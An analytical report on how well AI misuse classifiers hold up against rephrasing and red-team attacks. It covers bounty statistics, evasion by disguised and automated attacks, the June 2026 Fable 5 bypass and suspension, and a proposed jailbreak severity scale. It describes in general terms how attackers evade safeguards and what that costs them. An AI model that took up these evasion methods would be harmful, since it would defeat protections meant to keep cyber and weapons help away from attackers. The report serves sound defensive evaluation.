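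They trained it further on about 106,000 answers designed to correct this, then averaged the new weights with the old ones. The average F1 score on six English tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6. A low flip rate is therefore most convincing when the guard also passes a test in which the meaning changes and the verdict should too.

### Rewording the harmful request

The two main studies did not reword harmful requests, which are what an input classifier has to judge. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) did so in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, which tested Llama Guard 3 among other monitors. On ordinary requests, Llama Guard 3 ranked harmful ones above harmless ones essentially every time. On 2,248 reworded requests, it scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one only 81% of the time. At a threshold that typically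 flagged about 4.5% of the harmless requests, it caught 39.5% of the harmful ones.

Ordinary rewording caused only part of this large drop. Of the 1,712 harmful requests, 662 had ordinary changes such as slang, dialect, misspellings or a different sentence form, and the rest were deliberately disguised. The researchers also made harmless requests look suspicious, for example by asking for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Llama Guard 3 correctly allowed that request, but the chatbot Gemma 3 12B refused it.

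Some of the other results distinguish plain rewording from disguise. The 15 chatbots in the study typically refused about 65% of the plainly reworded harmful requests, compared with 32% of all the harmful ones. The researchers also tested Latent Guard, a simple method for detecting harm from a chatbot's internal activations. Plain rewording lowered its ranking score by 0.08 with 100 training examples of each kind, but by only 0.02 with 2,000, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One kind of deliberate disguise still lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the chatbot. More training data may therefore solve much of the problem of ordinary rewording but leave evasion largely unsolved.

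### Prompts the guard has not seen before

New requests also differ from old ones in subject and style, even when nobody has paraphrased anything. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly.

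The two sets are not directly comparable, because the new one has 135 harmful prompts and only ten harmless ones, while the public one has about 500 harmless prompts. A guard that lets nearly everything through would therefore do much better on the public set. Young's totals give only a range for the number of harmful prompts each guard caught, because they do not show how many of the ten harmless new prompts it got right.

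| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop in accuracy is real and very large for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. Llama Guard's accuracy also fell, by 26 points, but it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so the mix of prompts explains nearly all of the drop. Granite Guardian's accuracy dropped the least, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set.

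Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but could not prove it. The new prompts were also deliberately difficult and were not paraphrases of the public ones. The results show that a guard can score high on a benchmark and still perform poorly on new prompts, but not how often ordinary rewording would defeat Qwen3Guard.

Benchmark scores can be misleading when a classifier is tested on prompts from the same collections it was trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. The probes ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.6% of the time on new prompts from the same collections, but only 91.2% of the time on a collection left out of training. Across four language models, this gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

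Many of the collections contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well by recognising where a prompt came from. If all the harmless examples are office emails, the email format becomes evidence that a prompt is harmless. A second classifier could identify the source collection 96.6% of the time, so this shortcut would be easy to learn. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, but none closed the gap. Testing on an entire collection left out of training at least reveals the problem before the classifier is used by real people, whose requests don't come from any of the collections.

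## How well do classifiers hold against people trying to get past them?

Developers pay people to attack their classifiers, hoping to find the weaknesses before criminals do. In Anthropic's tests since 2025, most of these attackers have failed, but specialists who had several days have often made some progress.

### The 2025 system

Participants in Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming programme spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of the first system, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that produced fully detailed answers. But that prototype refused about 44% of traffic. A classifier that strict is hard to get past partly because it blocks so many requests of all kinds, so the result is weak evidence about any version that customers would accept.

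The researchers tested a more usable version with automated attacks. According to Anthropic, 86% of the attacks worked on the model without classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. The company also challenged the public to break the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

### Four systems compared

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published red-teaming results for four systems, ranging from a version of the 2025 design to the one that uses a probe. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning methods that worked on more than five of eight questions about weapons. The table's last column gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced each count.

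| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

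Four of the 13 methods that beat the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The people who found these four reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one method did as well against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. None did as well against the final system. The cascade's five vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, and the final system's single vulnerability took 30.

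The 30 hours include only the time spent by people who succeeded. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system in total, and the other 1,700 or so produced nothing of comparable value. An attacker cannot know in advance whether they will succeed.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time. Attackers beat each of the other three in under 30 hours. But this comparison favours a system with few discoveries, because the fastest of 13 successful attackers will usually be quicker than a single one, even if the two systems are equally hard to beat.

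### Is the newest system really the strongest?

The rates in the table fall from the oldest system to the newest, but the counts behind them are very small. The intervals assume that discoveries arrive at random, at a constant average rate. If the expected number of discoveries is λ, the chance of seeing exactly *k* is then

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / *k*!

This is the Poisson distribution, which also describes counts such as the number of calls to a helpline in an hour. The newest system's interval includes most of the oldest system's interval.

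Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the systems is real, so it helps to test the difference directly. The oldest and newest systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them in 893,000 queries, and the newest received 22% of those queries. If they were equally hard to beat, each vulnerability would have a 22% chance of belonging to the newest system, which would have about three on average. The chance that it would have one or none is

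0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15.

Luck alone would therefore produce a result this favourable about one time in seven. The improvement is plausible, but these counts are not enough to establish it. If testers had continued to about 560,000 queries without a second discovery, the upper end of the newest system's interval would have fallen to 0.010, which is the lower end of the oldest system's interval.

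There is somewhat better evidence for judging an answer together with the question, as all three newer systems do. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. By the same calculation, equally strong systems would differ this much in favour of the newer ones about 4.5% of the time. That is suggestive, but it would be more convincing if somebody had chosen this comparison before seeing the results. The three newer systems cannot be ranked from these counts.

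The intervals don't include the uncertainty from changes between the campaigns. The systems protected different models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference. For the cascade and the final system, the researchers gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria, which made the testing more efficient. That should have helped attackers, which makes the low counts more impressive. But the researchers also cut the rewards for methods that worked on fewer questions. Someone whose method worked on six of the eight had less reason to submit it, even though it would have counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

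A bounty also tests a system only against the people who take part, so it can miss weaknesses that a better-equipped team could find. Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that got the cascade to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

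### Attacks on Fable 5

Anthropic needed to know whether Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would withstand attack during long tasks as well as single questions. Its staff wrote a set of offensive tasks, such as developing ransomware and breaking into a system, that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If an attacker could not get the model to finish one, the reason was therefore probably the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill. Most of the testers in the table worked on these tasks.

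| Testers | System attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task; none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | Harmful single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance |
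| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions; some steps of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks; none universal |

The launch announcement reports that over 1,000 hours of bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak. According to the system card, nearly all of that testing was done on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not on Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had the same external classifier, but its probe read Opus 4.8's activations rather than Fable 5's. The two successful jailbreaks were for simpler tasks with more legitimate uses.

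The private bounty tested Fable 5 itself, but it was small. When none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, a rough upper limit on the true success rate is 3/*n*. For 2,000 submissions that is 0.15%, or 75 times the success rate in the public bounty (2 in 100,000). The private result is encouraging, but it is consistent with Fable 5 being considerably easier to beat than the stand-in.

Bounty participants also had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker had more freedom, as it could use up to 400 turns and start again when blocked. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their default safeguards, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%.

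This is a very large improvement over the earlier models' safeguards. The improvement may be smaller against an unfamiliar attacker, because Anthropic had also used automated attackers to generate training examples for Fable 5's classifiers. If the attacker in the test resembled those, the classifiers had already been trained on similar attacks. Anthropic does not consider the remaining 5% a sign of a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

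### Known attacks and new ones

The partner that tried 30 public jailbreaks asked Fable 5 to help plan cyberattacks, develop exploits and evade defences. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute also began with single questions about cyberattacks, and within a few hours it had a jailbreak that got answers to some of them.

The results are compatible because a developer can train a classifier on public jailbreaks but not on ones that nobody has invented yet. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar difference. Its automated attacks covered 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories, and both models resisted most of them. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies. The study covered much more than cybersecurity and tested the models' trained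 refusals together with any classifiers, so its results describe the whole system.

After about two more days, the UK institute's team could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute called these results interim and was still working on the attack when Fable 5 launched. It also warned that the time taken does not show how robust the safeguards are compared with others, because the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

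Long tasks were harder for other testers too. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safeguards, used Opus 4.8 behind Fable-like safeguards to find a way to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It had developed its method on an earlier version and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. It spent roughly another five days on a published automated attack, which produced some single answers and limited progress on longer tasks, but no universal jailbreak. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed.

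One reason is that a long task gives the classifier many chances to intervene. If a disguise gets each step past the classifier 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, a 30-step task would get through only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The attacker's real odds may be worse, because 10a Labs found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern once enough parts of an operation had appeared together.

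This weakness in short exchanges is less serious for cyberattacks, because one answer is usually not enough to carry one out. But a skilled attacker may need the model's help with only one difficult step.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

For Fable 5.1, the September version, Anthropic reran its automated attack with a revised set of tasks and found the safeguards about as robust as Fable 5's.

Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that Fable 5.1 had given only help that the rules allow. In four of the sessions, the testers ended up with a working exploit, but a weaker model had supplied the critical steps.

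Whether those four sessions count as failures depends on what the classifier is for. It applied the written rules correctly, so the developer can reasonably say nobody bypassed it. But judging whether access to Fable 5.1 helps an attacker also requires knowing how far the testers could have got with the weaker model alone. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results on their own, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little.

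Two other firms had less success. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan, which also runs the bounties, used an automated attacker trained on many attack strategies. It extracted useful information on none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 dual-use ones. By the 3/*n* rule, the true success rate on similar harmful questions could still be as high as 3%. The same attacker produced no working exploits in 24 tests on code with known flaws.

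Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2's safeguards are equally robust is harder to judge than the results for 5.1, which include the number of attempts and the names of outside testers.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

Getting past a classifier is useful only if the answer is still good. A customer who tricks the supermarket's recipe assistant into reviewing a film may find that the review confuses the characters and gets the ending wrong. The model has to follow the disguise while answering the question, which can make it less capable.

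Cunningham and colleagues measured how two disguises affected Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly normally, 32.3% under the first disguise and 49% under the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first disguise therefore left about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing (7.3 ÷ 49.2), and the second left about 49%.

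Such losses in accuracy matter most in a long project. If a model gets each of 20 necessary steps right 95% of the time, it completes the project correctly 36% of the time. If disguising the requests lowers the model's accuracy to 80% per step, the project's success rate falls to about 1%, although an expert could correct some of the mistakes.

To be useful, a disguised request also has to get better results from Mythos 5 than the attacker would get from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of building an exploit, and with safeguards off, Mythos 5 scored 78% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. By that measure, an attacker gains nothing from a disguise that halves Mythos 5's score. But Mythos 5 built 132 complete exploits and Opus 4.8 built 2, so even a badly impaired Mythos 5 could be worth the trouble to someone who needs a complete exploit.

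The difference between 32.3% and 49% worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce a model's ability even less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports an automated attack that evaded Anthropic's deployed biology classifier 92–100% of the time on three Claude models, with less than 5% loss of ability.

A developer therefore cannot count on disguised requests getting worse answers. How much quality drops depends on the attack, and an attacker with enough skill and money can look for one that avoids the drop. Lower quality may still protect against people who copy a crude method from the internet, though classifiers already stop most of those methods.

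### Slow, costly and detectable

Anthropic answers such evidence by arguing that classifiers don't have to be unbreakable if they make attacks slow and laborious enough to catch. The company expects Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promises to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

The argument is a reasonable one, and locks and safes work on the same principle. Its strength depends on how often failed attempts give the attacker away. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of producing a working jailbreak, and each failure has a probability *d* of leading the developer to notice and stop the attacker. When both are small, the chance that the attacker succeeds first is approximately

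*p* / (*p* + *d*).

If the chance that an attempt succeeds (*p*) is 1 in 198,000, as in the bounty on the final system, and the chance that it gets the attacker stopped (*d*) is 1 in 1,000, the attacker succeeds before being stopped only about 0.5% of the time. An expert who needs about 500 attempts would do so 67% of the time. Detection is very effective against people who have to guess thousands of times, but much less effective against experts. The value of *d* is invented. Red-teaming can't measure it, because bounty participants have permission to attack and nobody is trying to stop them.

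Real attackers should have a harder time than bounty participants in this respect, because they risk losing their accounts and Anthropic can search its 30 days of records for attacks spread over many requests. But *d* will be lower if Anthropic cannot tell that several attempts come from the same person.

The effort of finding a jailbreak also matters less if the finder can use it many times. Thirty hours is a lot of work for one answer, but it comes to less than two minutes per answer if the jailbreak produces a thousand. Other people may also be able to use the method without repeating the work. The jailbreak's value then depends on how soon the developer repairs the weakness. If a team needs five days to find a new jailbreak after each repair, and the developer takes two days to notice and repair each one, the team has a working jailbreak 29% of the time (2 ÷ 7). Cutting the repair time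 to 12 hours reduces that to 9%. Making classifiers harder to beat and repairing them faster both help, and a developer who neglects either loses much of the benefit of the other.

Anthropic has tried to build these considerations into a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4. In its description of the scale, the company scores four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do
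- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

A jailbreak that adds nothing gets an overall score of 0, regardless of its other scores. This is relevant to the bypass reported in June 2026, because weaker models could reproduce its results.

By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, the highest level, for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. This finding is weaker than it may sound because a jailbreak's score depends partly on how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find gets no points for discoverability, which makes sense if the main concern is how many people will use it. But a criminal group that had done that work could still use the jailbreak to harm people, even if no one else could find it. Anthropic can raise a score when it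 thinks the formula underestimates the danger, but only for jailbreaks it knows about.

Stopping misuse before it reaches a large scale is a good aim for ransomware, where the harm grows with the number of victims and a quick repair can prevent most of it. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a single success could be catastrophic and a later repair would not undo it. But a beginner who needs help at nearly every step of such a project has to keep using the jailbreak for weeks, and the AI developer might catch them at any point.

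An experienced team might need only a few answers. One reason Anthropic gave for widening Fable 5's biology safeguards was concern about well-resourced malicious actors, who could easily afford several days of expert work.

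## What happened when a bypass of a deployed classifier was reported?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and was shutting it down by that Friday evening. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cybersecurity classifiers, and the US Commerce Department had responded by barring foreign nationals from using the model. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks. People still disagree about whether the bypass released anything dangerous.

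### From release to suspension

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known online as Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a bypass, which was unrelated to Amazon. Pliny posted screenshots on X and claimed to have "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

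Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and the others contained only general information from public sources. It also said Pliny had persuaded the model to bypass its trained refusals, which does not turn off the separate classifiers. The distinction between refusals and classifiers is fair, and psychological manipulation isn't among the subjects the classifiers cover. But Anthropic was judging a claim about its own product, and screenshots are weak evidence for either side.

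The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. They already knew about these flaws, so the test did not uncover any new ones.

The Amazon researchers' findings soon reached the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with senior officials. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had several calls with the administration and argued that the bypass was narrow, according to Politico, as cited by Fortune (2026).

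The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving a foreign national access to a model counts as exporting it (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models online.

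Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the directive came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts may be right if officials discussed the bypass with Amodei without describing it as a national security threat.

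### How serious was the bypass?

The government said little in public about its reasons. The directive cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The administration described the finding as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", as quoted by CNAS. That description doesn't cover what an attacker could have done with the bypass.

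Anthropic's case rested mainly on a comparison with weaker models. It tested them on the flaws in Amazon's report, and many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the single exploit demonstration could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access only to work in the safety margin, which its classifiers block even though it is probably harmless.

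The comparison is good evidence that the reported answers gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could release, because every model can find the flaws that were tested. Any chatbot can say that a film is a comedy, but if a customer tricked the supermarket's recipe assistant into saying so, the supermarket would still want to know whether the same trick could produce a full review. Testing whether Amazon's technique could release abilities unique to Fable 5 would require flaws that the weaker models cannot find.

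Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying, arguing that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a commercial model and that the same rule, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases. The record of other models supports this. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, within six hours of starting, yet the directive on Fable 5 was the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. But the model behind Fable 5 was better at hacking than any model the public had used before, so a serious bypass of it would have mattered more.

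Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order and said the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic", CyberScoop reported. An unnamed person quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

### The security experts' objection

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic sent it to her privately. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she founded, she argued that the researchers had simply made defensive requests. She wrote that the ability they used "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs and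 verifying patches".

Defenders repeatedly find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. A model that helps with this has to identify what is wrong with the code, and some of its output could also help an attacker. Moussouris told Axios that all AI models need to help defenders in this way, "or we won't be able to scale our defense against attackers". She also expected foreign and open-weight models, which American export controls cannot restrict, to match Fable 5 within months.

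Other specialists agreed. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes widely about AI, called security exploits "the most important category of bugs" for coding models to fix. On 15 June, security professionals published an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". AInauten's *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* reports 76 signatories, including Alex Stamos and Paul Vixie.

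The letter is good evidence of what the profession thought about restricting defensive tools. Luta Security acknowledges that the other signatories had not yet read the paper, so the letter doesn't amount to 76 separate assessments of the bypass. Moussouris's judgement carries more weight, although Anthropic chose to show her the paper.

### The repair and its price

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behavior in Amazon's report. In the company's tests, the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the few answers that got through might contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It also said researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

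The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" gives some support to the person who had spoken of a licensing regime. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who had overseen export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

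Anthropic acknowledged that its repair, a new classifier, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging and sent them to Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had predicted this. "Routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense," she wrote, adding that most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos.

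Anthropic did not publish how many more requests the new version flagged, but even a small increase could affect many people. If programmers sent 10 million harmless coding requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flagged one more in every thousand, 10,000 more requests a day would go to the weaker model.

Moussouris was right about the drawback, but she also wrote that the behavior could not "meaningfully be fixed", and Anthropic did block the reported technique. Whether that was a meaningful fix depends on how much danger it removed, which was very little if every other model could give the same answers. Anthropic's later decision to let the public use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws also suggests that the block removed little danger.

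### Would the repair catch a reworded version?

Blocking a known technique over 99% of the time is useful because it stops people who copy the technique as reported, and it shows that the developer can respond within weeks. The figure does not measure how often the classifier blocks an attacker who changes the technique, because that attacker's requests differ from those used to calculate it.

Let *q* be the share of attempts that use the known version, and let *r* be the classifier's recall on reworded versions. If the classifier catches 99% of the known version, then

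overall recall = *q* × 0.99 + (1 − *q*) × *r*.

Suppose the classifier catches 99% of attempts that copy the known version and 60% (*r*) of those that alter it. If nine in ten attackers copy the known version (*q* = 90%), the classifier catches about 95% of attempts. Once attackers learn that this version no longer works, they have a reason to change it. If only one in ten still copies it, the unchanged classifier catches about 64%. As *q* approaches zero, overall recall approaches *r*.

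There are reasons to think *r* was well above zero in this case. Anthropic says it targeted the behavior, which is broader than a particular wording. Its classifiers also check the model's answer, and two differently worded requests for the same dangerous help should produce similar answers. The extra false positives also suggest that the new classifier reacts to more than the exact text of the reported requests, though a classifier can flag ordinary programmers' harmless requests and still miss a well-disguised harmful one.

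If the developer blocks only the reported wording, few other users will be affected, but attackers could easily get around the fix. A broader fix would be harder to get around, but it would also block more legitimate requests, because they lead to answers similar to the ones attackers want.

The developer can measure *r* by keeping some variations out of training and testing on them afterwards. These should include paraphrases, translations and attempts by people who know about the repair. The developer should also test harmless requests for similar help, because it could otherwise raise *r* simply by blocking more of everything. The result would still apply only to the kinds of variation the testers thought of. Trajectory Labs needed five days to make an older method work on Fable-like safeguards at launch, which shows that an update may delay an attacker without stopping them.

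No repair can close every gap. In June, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A single rule could block every request, so the difficulty is to block the harmful wordings while keeping the model usable. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives a slightly too simple explanation of the result, that finite rules cannot cover the infinite ways to word a request. The proof also doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a gap or how much harm it would allow, which a developer needs to know to decide how urgently to respond.

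### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious a bypass was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
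| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or models can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts' work |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the same technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
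| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | A trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The grader adds the four scores to get one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

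Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior for many offensive tasks is rated critical, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is rated informational.

The grader can raise the calculated level but not lower it. For example, the grader might raise it for a jailbreak that exploits a basic ability of the model, because that could take a long time to fix, or for one that becomes worse when combined with other jailbreaks the developer hasn't fixed yet.

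### The same answer, years apart

Grading stops if a jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain, so a jailbreak's level can fall to informational as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over servers remotely.

Suppose a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell at three different times and gives an identical answer each time. The first and last cases are hypotheticals from Anthropic's draft. The middle case is not in the draft, and the scores are invented except for the zeros, which follow the draft's rules.

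| Axis | December 2021, no other tool can find it | Later, a few tools can find it | Today, every scanner detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | 0 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 1 | 1 | Not scored |
| Total | 7 | 5 | CJS-0 |

Breadth is 0 because the technique in this example finds only one flaw. That score would make the 2021 jailbreak look less serious than it was, since a single flaw in such common software could expose a huge number of servers. The draft therefore lets the grader raise the level when one answer is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

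The falling score makes sense if the aim is to decide which jailbreak to repair first, because an attacker today gains nothing by tricking a model into revealing Log4Shell. But the score has fallen only because the flaw is now widely known, so it doesn't measure whether the classifier has improved. A technique that finds only Log4Shell today might later find an unknown flaw, and the grader would then have to score it again.

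By this rule, a grader who considered only the answers in the report would rate the Amazon bypass informational, because weaker models could produce the same answers. A grader who considered what else the technique might unlock would first need the harder test. The two sides could use the scale to describe their June disagreement in the same terms, but they could still have chosen different scores.

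### Who should do the scoring?

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, calls the four criteria a reasonable start but objects to AI companies maintaining the scale used to grade their own models. In the Amazon case, for example, Anthropic would have benefited commercially from a score of 0. The newsletter would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that already publishes a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The newsletter's author discloses having helped found that project.

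The newsletter also argues that the scale leaves out which systems the jailbroken model can access. The same technique is much more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. Software security had a similar problem with CVSS, the severity scale that inspired Anthropic's. A high CVSS score does not show whether anyone is actually exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet, and US federal agencies no longer base their repair deadlines on it.

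CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, before Anthropic published its draft. Three resemble Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the released material is, and how many people could obtain the method. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent. The UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 would have scored higher on depth after a few days, when the institute had extended it from single questions to multi-step work by an agent. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce and assess each reported jailbreak before the government chooses a response.

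Anthropic used its own scale in September, when it reported finding no critical jailbreak of its recent models. No other developer or government appears to have adopted the scale since, and the July draft seems to be the latest version.

Other changes did not require an agreed scale. Anthropic promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards, and prompt reports of significant jailbreaks. It opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to monitor submissions around the clock. If the process works, the people who can repair the classifier should receive the next report like Amazon's before it leads to another shutdown.

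### Holding back new models

By the autumn, Anthropic was worried that its classifiers might not be good enough for its next models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) writes that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. The essay says that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage describing the classifiers as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches.

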